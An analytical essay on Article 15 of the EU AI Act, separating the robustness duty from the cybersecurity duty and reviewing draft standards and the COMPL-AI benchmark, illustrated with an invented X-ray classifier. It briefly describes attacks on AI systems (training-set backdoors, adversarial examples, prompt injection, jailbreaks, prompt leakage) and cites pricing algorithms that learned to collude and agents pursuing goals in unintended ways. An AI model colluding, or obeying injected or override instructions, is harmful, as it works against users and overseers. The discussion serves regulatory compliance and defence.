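Nolte, Rateike and Finck match the robustness duty in paragraph 4 with what researchers call non-adversarial or distributional robustness, and the cybersecurity duty in paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. This is a good first guide for providers looking for relevant research, pointing them to papers on distribution shift and image corruption for paragraph 4 and papers on attacks for paragraph 5. But each legal duty also covers things outside its research counterpart.

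Feedback loops are one example. Suppose the X-ray software keeps learning from hospital records and tends to miss pneumonia in young adults. Busy radiologists accept some of its wrong "healthy" results, those results enter the records as correct labels, and the next update misses even more young patients. Researchers usually treat this as a fairness or bias problem. It involves a kind of distribution shift, because the labels drift away from the truth, but the system itself causes the drift. A test on images from a new scanner would not reveal it. The company can avoid the problem by selling a model that doesn't learn in use.

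Redundancy, such as a second server that takes over when the first one fails, makes the product more robust in the Act's sense but has no effect on the model's test scores. Fail-safe plans can lower those scores. Recital 75 describes mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. For example, the X-ray software might detect that images from a new scanner are unusually bright, stop giving results, and send every patient to a radiologist. That may be the best response under paragraph 4, but a model that gives no answers gets zero on an ordinary robustness benchmark, where the score is the share of correct answers.

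Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that paragraph 4's reference to interaction with "other systems" could also require providers of AI agents to guard against failures that arise between systems. They cite a study in which adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude and raised margins at customers' expense, though nobody had attacked the algorithms and no component had broken down. They also complain that the Act's examples of robustness measures mostly concern technical faults, which leaves out an agent that has no technical fault but pursues its goal in a way nobody intended.

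Adversarial robustness is only part of the cybersecurity duty. It concerns altered inputs and doesn't cover poisoning, which happens during training. A model can withstand every small change to an X-ray and still contain a back door that an intruder planted through the training set. Confidentiality attacks are even less related to adversarial robustness. In *membership inference*, which Recital 76 gives as an example, an attacker works out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. This doesn't change the system's outputs or performance, so it is hard to fit even under the opening sentence of paragraph 5, and researchers generally treat it as a privacy problem.

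Paragraph 5 ends its list of attacks with "model flaws", although a flaw isn't an attack. The phrase more plausibly means weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, which are the subject of the paragraph's opening sentence. If it meant any defect in a model, paragraph 5 would overlap with much of paragraph 4, because most errors come from some defect. On the narrower reading, a model's habit of recognising pneumonia from hooks at the edge of the image is a cybersecurity matter only if somebody could add a fake hook to an image to change the result, which seems quite possible.

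### Readings that put attacks under robustness

Tamponi and colleagues combine the two duties, counting both adversarial and natural robustness as parts of the Act's robustness requirement. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In the first, researchers trained a model to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested it with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States to see whether it worked on a different population. Both studies measured how well the model separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the attacks or the change in population.

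Tamponi and colleagues use the comparison to argue that the right robustness test depends on the context. Digital pathology faces a plausible risk of manipulation, and the X-ray model faces a change of population. This is sensible advice on where to concentrate effort, but it could mislead as a guide to compliance. Under Article 15, the tissue-slide study is evidence for paragraph 5 and the X-ray study is evidence for paragraph 4, but both products would be subject to both paragraphs. The X-ray company can argue that its closed network calls for lighter protection against attacks, but having distribution shift as its main problem doesn't exempt it from the duty to provide that protection.

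Gardhouse and colleagues use "robustness" in two senses and attribute both to Article 15. In their chapter on performance it means stable behaviour under changing conditions, while in their chapter on misuse it means that a system keeps working properly when users or outsiders deliberately try to get around its safeguards. They recognise the difference, since a footnote explains that the misuse chapter deals only with adversarial robustness.

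Paragraph 5 of Article 15, which has been quoted to support the misuse meaning of "robustness", does not contain that word. It refers to technical solutions "aiming to ensure the cybersecurity" of the system, while paragraph 4 describes how providers may achieve "robustness". Recital 77 also separates the two, letting some providers satisfy the cybersecurity requirements through another law "without prejudice to the requirements related to robustness and accuracy". That reservation would be hard to apply if robustness already included resistance to attack.

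Even for a company that must meet both duties, the distinction matters when someone else supplies the evidence. A company might order a "robustness test" from a laboratory, receive a score under AutoAttack, and file it under paragraph 4. It would then have no evidence about noise, new scanners or server faults. Similarly, a standard that covers only one duty doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the other.

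Engineers can keep their own vocabulary if they also cite the relevant paragraph of Article 15. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, define robustness broadly as stability in performance, safety and security across contexts and time. They list 23 duties in the Act as relevant to it. Their worked example concerns prompts in which particular characters cause a language model to produce profanity or leak hidden instructions. The proposed defences range from filtering out such characters to retraining the model. They describe this work as adversarial robustness but tie it explicitly to Article 15, paragraph 5, so a regulator would know which duty it concerns.

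### How the split arose

The broad use of "robustness" has precedent in EU policy. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the Commission, published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection and research ethics, reproduces the group's explanation that systems should behave reliably even when other agents "interact with the system in an adversarial manner". The group divided the requirement into four parts: resilience to attack, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. The summary in which robustness includes accuracy and cybersecurity therefore fits these guidelines fairly well, although it is mistaken about Article 15.

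The Commission's White Paper on AI followed in February 2020 and moved accuracy into the requirement's heading, which became "robustness and accuracy". It proposed that systems should be accurate, produce reproducible outcomes, cope with errors and inconsistencies, and withstand both open attacks and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms. The same requirement therefore still covered both accidents and attacks.

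The Commission's proposal for the Act introduced the separation in April 2021. Its Article 15 already had the present title, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", with one paragraph on errors, faults and inconsistencies and another on attacks by unauthorised third parties. A likely reason for the change is the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which set up its own system of certificates. The 2021 proposal let those certificates count towards compliance, so it needed a separate cybersecurity requirement that a certificate could satisfy.

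Negotiations took three more years. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The two reached an informal agreement that December, and the Official Journal published the Act on 12 July 2024. The division between accidents and attacks survived, but the details changed:

| | 2021 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness duty | Paragraph 3: systems "shall be resilient" | Paragraph 4: "as resilient as possible" |
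| Measures for robustness | Redundancy, backup and fail-safe plans | The same, plus technical and organisational measures |
| Cybersecurity duty | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
| Attacks named | Data poisoning, adversarial examples | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |

The final version of Article 15 added a paragraph on benchmarks, which raised the number of each later paragraph by one. Papers that rely on the proposal therefore cite the duties in those later paragraphs by their old numbers.

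The older vocabulary also reappears in Recital 27 of the final text, which restates the expert group's seven principles. In that recital, "technical robustness and safety" covers both "robustness in the case of problems" and resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Recital 75 uses "technical robustness" only for errors, faults and unexpected situations. Someone who reads only Recital 27 could therefore reasonably conclude that robustness in the Act includes resistance to attack.

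Recital 27 is a weaker objection to the narrow reading than it first appears. It describes its principles as non-binding and leaves the Act's binding requirements unaffected. A recital can help to interpret an unclear article, but it can't override one. The recital's definition of "technical robustness and safety" is broad, but within it "robustness" applies to "problems" and "resilience" to attacks, so "robustness" itself is about as narrow as in paragraph 4.

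### When a user is the attacker

The cybersecurity duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but the Act doesn't define "unauthorised third parties". An intruder who breaks into a hospital's network plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether an ordinary user does.

An insurer might let claimants upload their own X-rays, and a claimant with a valid account might edit an image so that the software detects pneumonia in healthy lungs. He was allowed to use the upload page, but nobody had allowed him to submit doctored images. He falls under paragraph 5 if "unauthorised" refers to what a person does, but not if it refers to whether the person may log in.

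Recital 76 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) refers to "malicious third parties", while Article 15 uses the word "unauthorised". A test based on motive would easily cover the claimant, but it would work poorly in other cases, such as a student who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards for fun. Neither wording covers a security tester whom the company has hired to attack the product, because the tester is neither malicious nor unauthorised.

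The broader reading, under which paragraph 5 also covers attacks by people with permission to use the system, is better, mainly because of the attacks the paragraph lists. These include adversarial examples, which are inputs, and the people best placed to supply inputs are those with permission to do so. If paragraph 5 excluded them, its reference to adversarial examples would cover little more than intruders and people who tamper with objects in front of a camera. Nolte and colleagues' view that jailbreaks are closer to the cybersecurity duty also makes most sense on the broader reading, since the person who writes a jailbreak is usually a user.

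The term "third party" must still exclude some people. A hospital that changes the alert threshold against the instructions is hard to call a third party, because it is the *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. A radiographer employed by the hospital who crops images to get the result she wants is a borderline case, and no court has considered one.

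If paragraph 5 turned out not to cover users, the provider would still have some responsibility. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the risk management duty in Article 9 includes risks from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, defined as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Doctored insurance claims are surely foreseeable, so the company would have to consider them in its risk assessment, but without the list of attacks in paragraph 5 as a guide.

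Paragraph 4 might also apply, because it mentions interaction with natural persons. But it would fit the case of a fraudster less well than that of an honest user who uploads an image upside down.

### How much is enough

Article 15 sets the required level in three ways. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Paragraph 5 simply states that systems "shall be resilient" against attacks, though the technical solutions need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

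Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" sets no limit on the resilience a company must provide. If a backup server cuts the X-ray software's downtime from 40 hours a year to two, a third server might cut it to a few minutes, and a fourth further still. "Appropriate" would let the company stop when the remaining downtime does little harm. The two standards are compatible if "possible" means possible within the state of the art and at a cost that the intended purpose justifies. Even then, "as resilient as possible" may add something, because a company that left out a cheap and well-known safeguard could breach paragraph 4 even if its product performed acceptably overall.

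The unqualified wording of paragraph 5 can't be taken literally either. The best defended model on the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet misclassifies more than a third of images under attack. A duty to withstand every attack would rule out every model on the leaderboard, so the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1 has to limit this duty as well.

The standards also conflict when one change to a model affects several duties. Replacing version A with version B greatly improves accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy to 88 percent on clean images and 82 percent on the new scanner. The company could defend the loss on clean images by arguing that 88 percent is still appropriate. The loss on the new scanner is harder to defend, because version A shows that a more resilient model was possible. The Act doesn't rank the three duties or explain how to trade one against another. The company might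 keep version A and protect it by controlling who can submit images.

It can use that solution because Article 15 applies to the whole system. Version A is extremely fragile as a model, but a system built around it could still be reasonably secure if it accepts images only from the hospital's own scanners and checks that nobody has changed them on the way. Conversely, if a company put version B behind a login page with a default password, an intruder could change the diagnoses directly without altering an image. Paragraph 5 lists measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, but the usual score for accuracy under attack measures only whether the model's answers stay correct during one.

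The remaining unclear word in paragraph 1 is "consistently". Gardhouse and colleagues find no definition of it in the Act or in prevailing technical standards. They report that in practice people measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Suppose one X-ray product finds 91, 90 and 92 percent of pneumonias in three successive months and another finds 97, 80 and 96 percent. Both average 91 percent, but only the first looks consistent. The Act doesn't specify how much variation is acceptable. It can't sensibly forbid improvement, so an update that raises the figure to 96 percent and keeps it there should be acceptable.

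A consistency measure of this kind has the same weaknesses as the metric it is based on. For the X-ray software, the metric is fairly clear because later tests can usually establish whether a patient had pneumonia. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this sort of task with allocating limited housing assistance, where an AI agent has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. No single allocation is unambiguously correct, so there is no accuracy figure to keep stable.

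### Certificates under other cybersecurity laws

A provider can meet part of Article 15 with documents produced under other EU laws, and these laws differ in how they separate accidents from attacks. Under Article 42(2), as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers them.

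The Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity as the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt those systems. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so a burst pipe above a server room would count, although under the AI Act the resulting crash is a matter of robustness.

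If the X-ray company obtains a certificate that covers backups and recovery after a flood, it has measures that paragraph 4 recommends for robustness. But the presumption in Article 42(2) covers only the cybersecurity requirements, so the company would have to present the same backups again as evidence of robustness, without the presumption. A certificate designed for ordinary computer systems may also contain nothing on adversarial examples, in which case the presumption doesn't cover the AI-specific part of paragraph 5. A manager who sees "cybersecurity" on both documents could easily miss both gaps.

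Recital 77 concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law that sets security requirements for products with digital elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77* page, a product that meets those requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The risk assessment must then consider attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, so this route deals better with the second gap. The provider must still prove robustness and accuracy separately. A company that sells hiring software for customers to install could use this route, but the X-ray company can't, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

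### Application dates and official guidance

Article 15 was originally due to apply from August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The EU postponed both dates in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) records the Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which includes the X-ray software. The article's wording did not change, so its ambiguities remain.

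Commission guidelines could resolve some of them. Article 96 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on a different subject, the classification of systems as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss that draft but cite no Commission guidelines on Article 15. For the article's meaning, they rely on legal commentaries, research papers and the expert group's 2019 guidelines.

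The AI Act Service Desk offers a short summary of Article 15, with a warning that it is not legally binding. The summary correctly keeps robustness and cybersecurity separate, but its statement that systems "should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults" omits "as possible", the words a provider most needs the Commission to explain.

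## Turning Article 15 into tests: the draft standards and the COMPL-AI benchmark

Without official guidance on Article 15, a provider that wants to test its system has two main sources. Standards committees are writing test procedures, which may eventually carry a presumption of conformity. Researchers have also built COMPL-AI, which groups existing language-model benchmarks under the principles of the AI Act. Developers can already run COMPL-AI, but it has no legal effect.

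### The international standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly write the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model inside the X-ray software. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it distinguishes statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops on altered data, from formal methods, which give mathematical proofs, and empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement.

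Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which include certified robustness. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025. Part 3 is closest to what the X-ray company has done, since a test on images from a new scanner is a statistical test.

None of the three parts gives a presumption of conformity. Part 1 is a technical report that CEN and CENELEC adopted as a European document. Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard, but the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. The first standard written for the AI Act to be cited there was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. EN 18286 concerns how a company organises its work, so following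 it is no evidence that the X-ray software will work with a new scanner.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 25059, sets out a quality model for AI systems, which is a list of qualities that buyers and developers should consider. It makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability. Tamponi and colleagues report that the threats it lists include unseen, biased, invalid and adversarial data, as well as external interference and environmental conditions. An engineer who follows this standard will therefore count attacks under robustness, as most researchers do, and will have to move the evidence about attacks to paragraph 5 when preparing the Article 15 file.

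### Why "any circumstances" cannot be tested

The draft of Part 3 keeps Part 1's definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system meets this definition if it is taken literally. For example, X-ray software can't find pneumonia in an image taken with the detector switched off.

A weaker version, "any circumstances that could reasonably occur", still goes beyond what testing can show. Suppose the company tests 1,000 randomly chosen images and the software gets them all right. If its true failure rate were 0.3 percent, it would pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05). So the test can't rule out a few failures per thousand patients. It also covers only the hospitals and scanners the images came from, and a larger sample from the same places wouldn't change that.

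ISO/IEC deal with the problem by requiring the provider to specify the circumstances. The provider has to define and document the system's intended *domain*, the range of inputs it is meant to handle, and then state which unusual conditions the test covers. According to the draft, nobody can list every way of specifying those conditions, because the conditions depend on how the system is used.

It then divides robustness into two kinds. *In-domain robustness* concerns rare or difficult inputs within the intended domain. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, these might be speech with background noise or borrowed English words. *Out-of-domain robustness* concerns inputs from outside that domain, such as Austrian German, or the same kinds of input in different proportions.

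The second case can arise even if a company changes nothing. Suppose the X-ray software finds 94 percent of pneumonias in men and 84 percent in women. It finds 89 percent of cases in a hospital where half the pneumonia patients are women, and 86 percent in one where 80 percent are women. The draft treats this three-point drop as a robustness concern, even though the model and the kinds of images are the same in both hospitals.

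The two categories don't correspond to the two duties in Article 15. The ISO/IEC draft puts adversarial robustness under in-domain robustness, alongside noise and poor microphones, whereas the Act puts attacks under cybersecurity. The draft is also slightly inconsistent, since it puts its paragraph on distribution shift under the in-domain heading. If a report states only "in-domain robustness: passed", a regulator would therefore have to look at the individual tests to tell whether the result concerns paragraph 4, paragraph 5 or both.

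Whether a bad result counts as a failure within the domain also depends on how the provider defines that domain. If the X-ray company includes chest images from any hospital scanner, a bad result on a new scanner is a failure within the domain, but if it includes only images from one scanner model, the same result describes performance outside it. The company can honestly use the narrow definition as long as the instructions for use contain the same limit. It's a problem if the sales department promises that the system "works with your existing equipment".

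### What a provider would have to do under Part 3

The draft covers a system from conception to retirement. At the start, the provider specifies which changes the system should withstand and how severe they may be. It also sets the passing thresholds, either then or during development, after measuring baseline performance. Before release, it tests the system against each kind of change separately where possible, and then against meaningful combinations. The provider of the X-ray software, for example, could test it with a worn detector, with a new scanner, and then with a new scanner that has a worn detector.

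Some of the later steps cover failures that research benchmarks tend to miss. Converting a network to run on different hardware can change its arithmetic, so ISO/IEC recommend checking that the converted version still meets the thresholds. During use, the provider must regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment. If the system continues to learn, the provider must test each update on both new and older data. This would help with the feedback loop in which radiologists' mistaken approvals teach the software to miss pneumonia in young adults. The new records contain the mistakes, so the software might pass a test on those alone, but the older records still have the right labels.

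There are several ways to do the measuring. The simplest is the drop in performance between normal and difficult conditions, and the system counts as robust in that respect if the drop is below the threshold. Here is how the invented versions A and B of the X-ray classifier would do with a threshold of five points:

| Change tested | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Drop of 13 points: fails | Drop of 3 points: passes |
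| New scanner | Drop of 4 points: passes | Drop of 6 points: fails |

Neither version passes both tests, but Version C, which flags every patient as having pneumonia, does. A robustness certificate therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

Another method measures how often a specific change to the input alters the output. The provider might rotate each X-ray by two degrees and record how many results flip from healthy to pneumonia or back. The test costs less because no radiologist has to label the images, but it misses answers that are wrong both before and after the rotation. A third method uses sampling designed to find rare events to estimate the probability of a failure, then compares it with a maximum set in advance. Unlike a formal proof, this can't guarantee that no failure exists, but it can search more widely and find actual failures.

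The draft also suggests measuring the model's uncertainty, on the grounds that low uncertainty indicates robustness. This is a weak indicator, because an attacked model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as the mole classifier did in the example from Finlayson and colleagues.

For attacks, ISO/IEC propose measuring the error rate when an attacker may change the input by up to a fixed amount. This avoids the problem with version C, which would show an error rate of 50 percent. But the draft doesn't specify the amount or how strong the attack must be. The acceptable methods it lists include the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss, and the repeated search used in adversarial training. A model can resist the single step but fail badly against the longer search. The draft leaves the choice of attack to the provider, although the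 re-tests with AutoAttack showed that this choice can change a score a great deal.

In one respect, the draft suits Article 15 better than research benchmarks do, because ISO/IEC accept that organisational measures can provide robustness, such as handing control to a person when the system detects unusual input. The test is then whether the system recognises such input, so a fail-safe plan for unusual images would count in favour of X-ray software.

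### The European drafts: one document becomes three

The European committee responsible for AI standards, known as JTC 21, first planned to deal with accuracy and robustness together. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, from the German standards body, shows a project begun in May 2025 under the number prEN 18229-2 and the title "Accuracy and robustness". ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

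That plan has changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists 18229-2 as the standard on transparency and has no part for accuracy or robustness. Two new projects, 18229-4 on accuracy and 18229-5 on robustness, began on 4 August 2026. A separate working group has written a different draft, prEN 18282, on attacks on AI systems.

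| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force as a harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Originally accuracy and robustness, now transparency | Draft edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026 |
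| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 |

The new arrangement follows the three duties of Article 15 more closely. The Commission's request for standards already listed accuracy and robustness separately, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. Providers will be able to see which document supports which paragraph of the article.

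The renumbering has left some confusing references. DIN still lists 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that describes a standard on transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends 18229-2 as an important technical reference in its non-binding guide to robustness. A company that follows this advice and buys the new draft will probably get a document about transparency. International work may add to the confusion. In February 2026, ISO and IEC began a project on assessing the resilience of AI systems, separate from their robustness series. Because the Act uses "resilient" in two duties, a provider can't tell from the title alone which one that document could help with.

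In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts. A standard can also skip the usual final vote if national members approve it at the *enquiry*, the stage when they and other interested parties comment on a draft. This saves time, but comments from the enquiry are then not addressed until the next edition, so the first edition might keep a weak test despite a sound objection to it.

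The enquiry for EN 18286 was due to start shortly after October 2025, and the standard gained legal effect almost exactly a year later. If the robustness standard takes as long to get from enquiry to legal effect, its draft would have to go to enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be ready by December 2027, when the robustness duty starts to apply to hiring software and other sensitive uses. The project began only in August, although the experts can reuse work from the earlier combined draft. The human oversight part of the same series was already further along, with a German comment period that ended in October 2026. The X-ray company has more time, since its duties start in August 2028.

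### How the cybersecurity draft handles attacks

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and DIN (2026) took comments in Germany until 15 July. The draft's page gives January 2027 as the publication date. The draft's stated purpose is to support Article 15(5), and it covers the attacks listed there, from data poisoning to model flaws.

For each kind of attack, the draft has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, the same verbs as in Article 15(5). To prevent attacks with doctored X-rays, the company could use adversarial training or limit who may submit images. To detect them, it could check that the file hasn't changed since it left the scanner. It might respond by sending suspicious images to a radiologist, resolve the incident by closing the route the attacker used, and control the damage by reviewing every result from the same source.

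The draft's definitions settle, or at least narrow, some of the questions that the Act leaves open. The draft defines a *model flaw* as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits to compromise the system. This supports the narrower reading of the Act's "model flaws", which leaves ordinary errors out of Article 15(5). The draft also defines *direct prompt injection* as an attack in which someone gives a system instructions crafted to make it act contrary to its intended use. Users are best placed to do that, so the working group seems to accept that a user can be an attacker. The Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" had left this uncertain.

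It is less helpful about the attacker's motive. The introduction uses the Act's phrase "unauthorized third parties", but the definition of cybersecurity follows Recital 76 and refers to "malicious" third parties. It therefore remains hard to say whether a student who tricks a chatbot for fun falls under cybersecurity.

The definition of an adversarial example is also a little odd. The Act describes inputs designed to cause a mistake, but the draft describes an input with a small perturbation that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and mentions the designer's intention only in a note and an example. On a literal reading, an X-ray with a speck of dust that changes the model's output would qualify, but one with a large fake hook pasted into the corner would not, because the change isn't small. The draft does cover the hook under *model evasion*, which it defines as any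 attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. The dust is a robustness problem, and the robustness standard will need to state that it covers such cases.

CEN and CENELEC sell the draft, which costs from €149.80 at DIN. The free sample has the definitions and a table of contents. The table of contents shows that the testing clause has headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

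What the attacker knows can change a test result more than the choice of model does. In a *white-box* test, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which pixels to change. In a *black-box* test, the attacker can only submit images and see the answers. Version A's 3 percent under attack assumes a white-box attacker. An outsider limited to ten submissions would do far less damage. The company could reasonably argue for a black-box test if it keeps the model's parameters secret and limits the number of submissions, but not if it built the classifier on a model that anyone can download and study.

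According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. But the acceptance criteria take up less than a page, since the documentation clause begins on the same page, and that leaves little room for numerical limits for every kind of high-risk system, from X-ray readers to exam proctoring. The pass mark more likely depends on the risk that each provider identifies. This would fit the draft's principles, which state that no provider can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and let a provider use another technique when one isn't reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

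A provider also can't rely on prEN 18282 for all of Article 15(5). The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as password protection, so the presumption of conformity would cover only the AI-specific part.

### Who chooses the tests

Under these documents, the provider makes most of the decisions that determine the result. It defines the domain, lists the changes to test and sets the threshold. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards of this kind allow arbitrary choices and "superficial compliance". For example, a company whose model handles noise well but new scanners badly has an incentive to name noise as the main risk.

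They wrote in November 2025, when the contents of ISO's Part 3 were still uncertain. The draft that followed a few weeks later partly supports what they wrote. It names methods and requires justifications, but it doesn't specify which scanners, patient groups or image faults the maker of an X-ray classifier should include. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the European accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector", and the robustness part belongs to the same series.

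In place of a single general document, Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers:

- General standards would fix the vocabulary, principles and minimum evidence for every system.
- Standards for particular fields would list the changes that matter there, with their causes and possible remedies. The list would take account of the use, the data and the type of model.
- The standards bodies would run a public collection of good practices and benchmarks, where companies could report their experience and suggest new methods.
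- *Regulatory sandboxes*, which are test environments supervised by national authorities, would check systems under realistic conditions.

For chest X-rays, the second layer might require testing on images from several manufacturers' scanners, from portable bedside machines, and from hospitals whose images weren't used in training.

The argument for general standards is mostly practical. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that general standards are more efficient to write and maintain. JTC 21 missed its deadlines even though it was writing only general standards, and writing separate ones for medical imaging, hiring, exam marking and border control would take many more experts. General standards also help companies that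 sell to several sectors, and they cover new uses that don't yet have their own requirements.

Tamponi and colleagues ask for an "exhaustive" list of possible changes in each field, but admit that identifying every risk is unrealistic. The list would therefore have the same weakness as "any circumstances", on a smaller scale. It could even make matters worse if companies trained their models only on the listed changes, as happened with the defended image models that resisted only the attacks their developers had trained against. Companies that may add methods to the public collection could also choose ones that favor their own models.

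An incomplete list of tests is still better than none, and the Commission's request provides a basis for such a list. Tamponi and colleagues read the request as meaning that standards should offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on when to apply each, and should cover particular fields where relevant. A short list of compulsory tests for each major field, to which providers could add, would prevent them from relying only on the most convenient tests, and it wouldn't have to foresee everything. One standard now in preparation, prEN 18281, covers evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. It is more specific than the trustworthiness series, although computer vision still includes tasks as different as analysing X-rays and reading number plates.

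In the meantime, an assessor can ask for the justifications that the drafts require. An outside certifier examines most medical AI, and will read the X-ray company's reasons for testing on one scanner. Many providers of hiring and education software will assess their own products, so nobody outside the company would review their justifications until a regulator asks for them.

### COMPL-AI: the Act as a set of benchmarks

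Providers have almost no choice of tests under COMPL-AI, a benchmark for large language models. Philipp Guldimann, Alexander Spiridonov and colleagues from the university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI introduced it in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024).

Guldimann and colleagues derived technical requirements from the Act's general ethical principles in Recital 27, then looked for existing benchmarks that could measure each requirement. They divided the principle of "technical robustness and safety" into one requirement called robustness and predictability and another called cyberattack resilience, which resembles the division between paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15.

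These are the main tests behind the two requirements:

| Test | What the model has to do | Closest part of Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered exam questions | Keep answering correctly when the wording changes, for example through misspellings | Paragraph 4 |
| Contrast sets | Notice a small edit that changes the right answer | Accuracy, in paragraph 1 |
| Monotonicity checks | Make forecasts that fit together | Unclear |
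| Self-consistency checks | Avoid contradicting its own statements | Unclear |
| Goal hijacking and prompt leakage | Ignore attempts to override or extract its instructions | Paragraph 5 |
| Rule following | Keep to simple rules when a user tries to get around them | Paragraph 5 |

The altered exam questions are closest to the usual idea of robustness, since the answer should stay the same, whereas in a contrast set it should change. For example, swapping the two verbs in the film review "I expected to hate it and I loved it" makes the review negative, so a model that still classifies it as positive has failed. ISO/IEC's draft covers both cases because it requires the provider to specify whether the output should stay fixed or respond to the change. But changing an answer that should stay the same is a different fault from keeping one that should change, and averaging the results hides which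 fault the model has.

The monotonicity checks use facts such as sports records. A model that predicts a men's 100-metre record of 9.5 seconds for 2030 shouldn't predict 9.6 seconds for 2035, because a record can't get slower. This is a sensible check of whether forecasts are consistent with each other, but it doesn't test whether they are accurate, since a model that predicts 5 seconds for both years would pass. It also doesn't test what Article 15 means by performing "consistently" throughout the lifecycle, which concerns how performance varies over time.

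Each test produces a score between 0 and 1, and COMPL-AI averages the scores into broader figures. A model that gets 0.9 for robustness and 0.4 for cyberattack resilience has the same average as one that gets 0.65 for both. Under the Act, the first model's good result on misspelled questions can't make up for its weakness against attacks, because a high-risk system has to meet both duties. A company should therefore look at the individual scores rather than the average.

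Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 well-known models and found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Reuters published some of the results in *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average score, 0.89. On the test for hijacked prompts, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 and Mistral's 8x7B Instruct scored 0.38. The lowest scores for discriminatory output included 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.37 for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat. These models are now old, and the numbers are useful mainly as an example of how much a model's results can vary between tests even when its average is respectable.

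### Whether the scores are evidence for Article 15

The larger difficulty is that COMPL-AI tests models, while Article 15 applies to high-risk systems. A company that builds hiring software on top of a language model, for example, must meet Article 15's requirements for the whole product.

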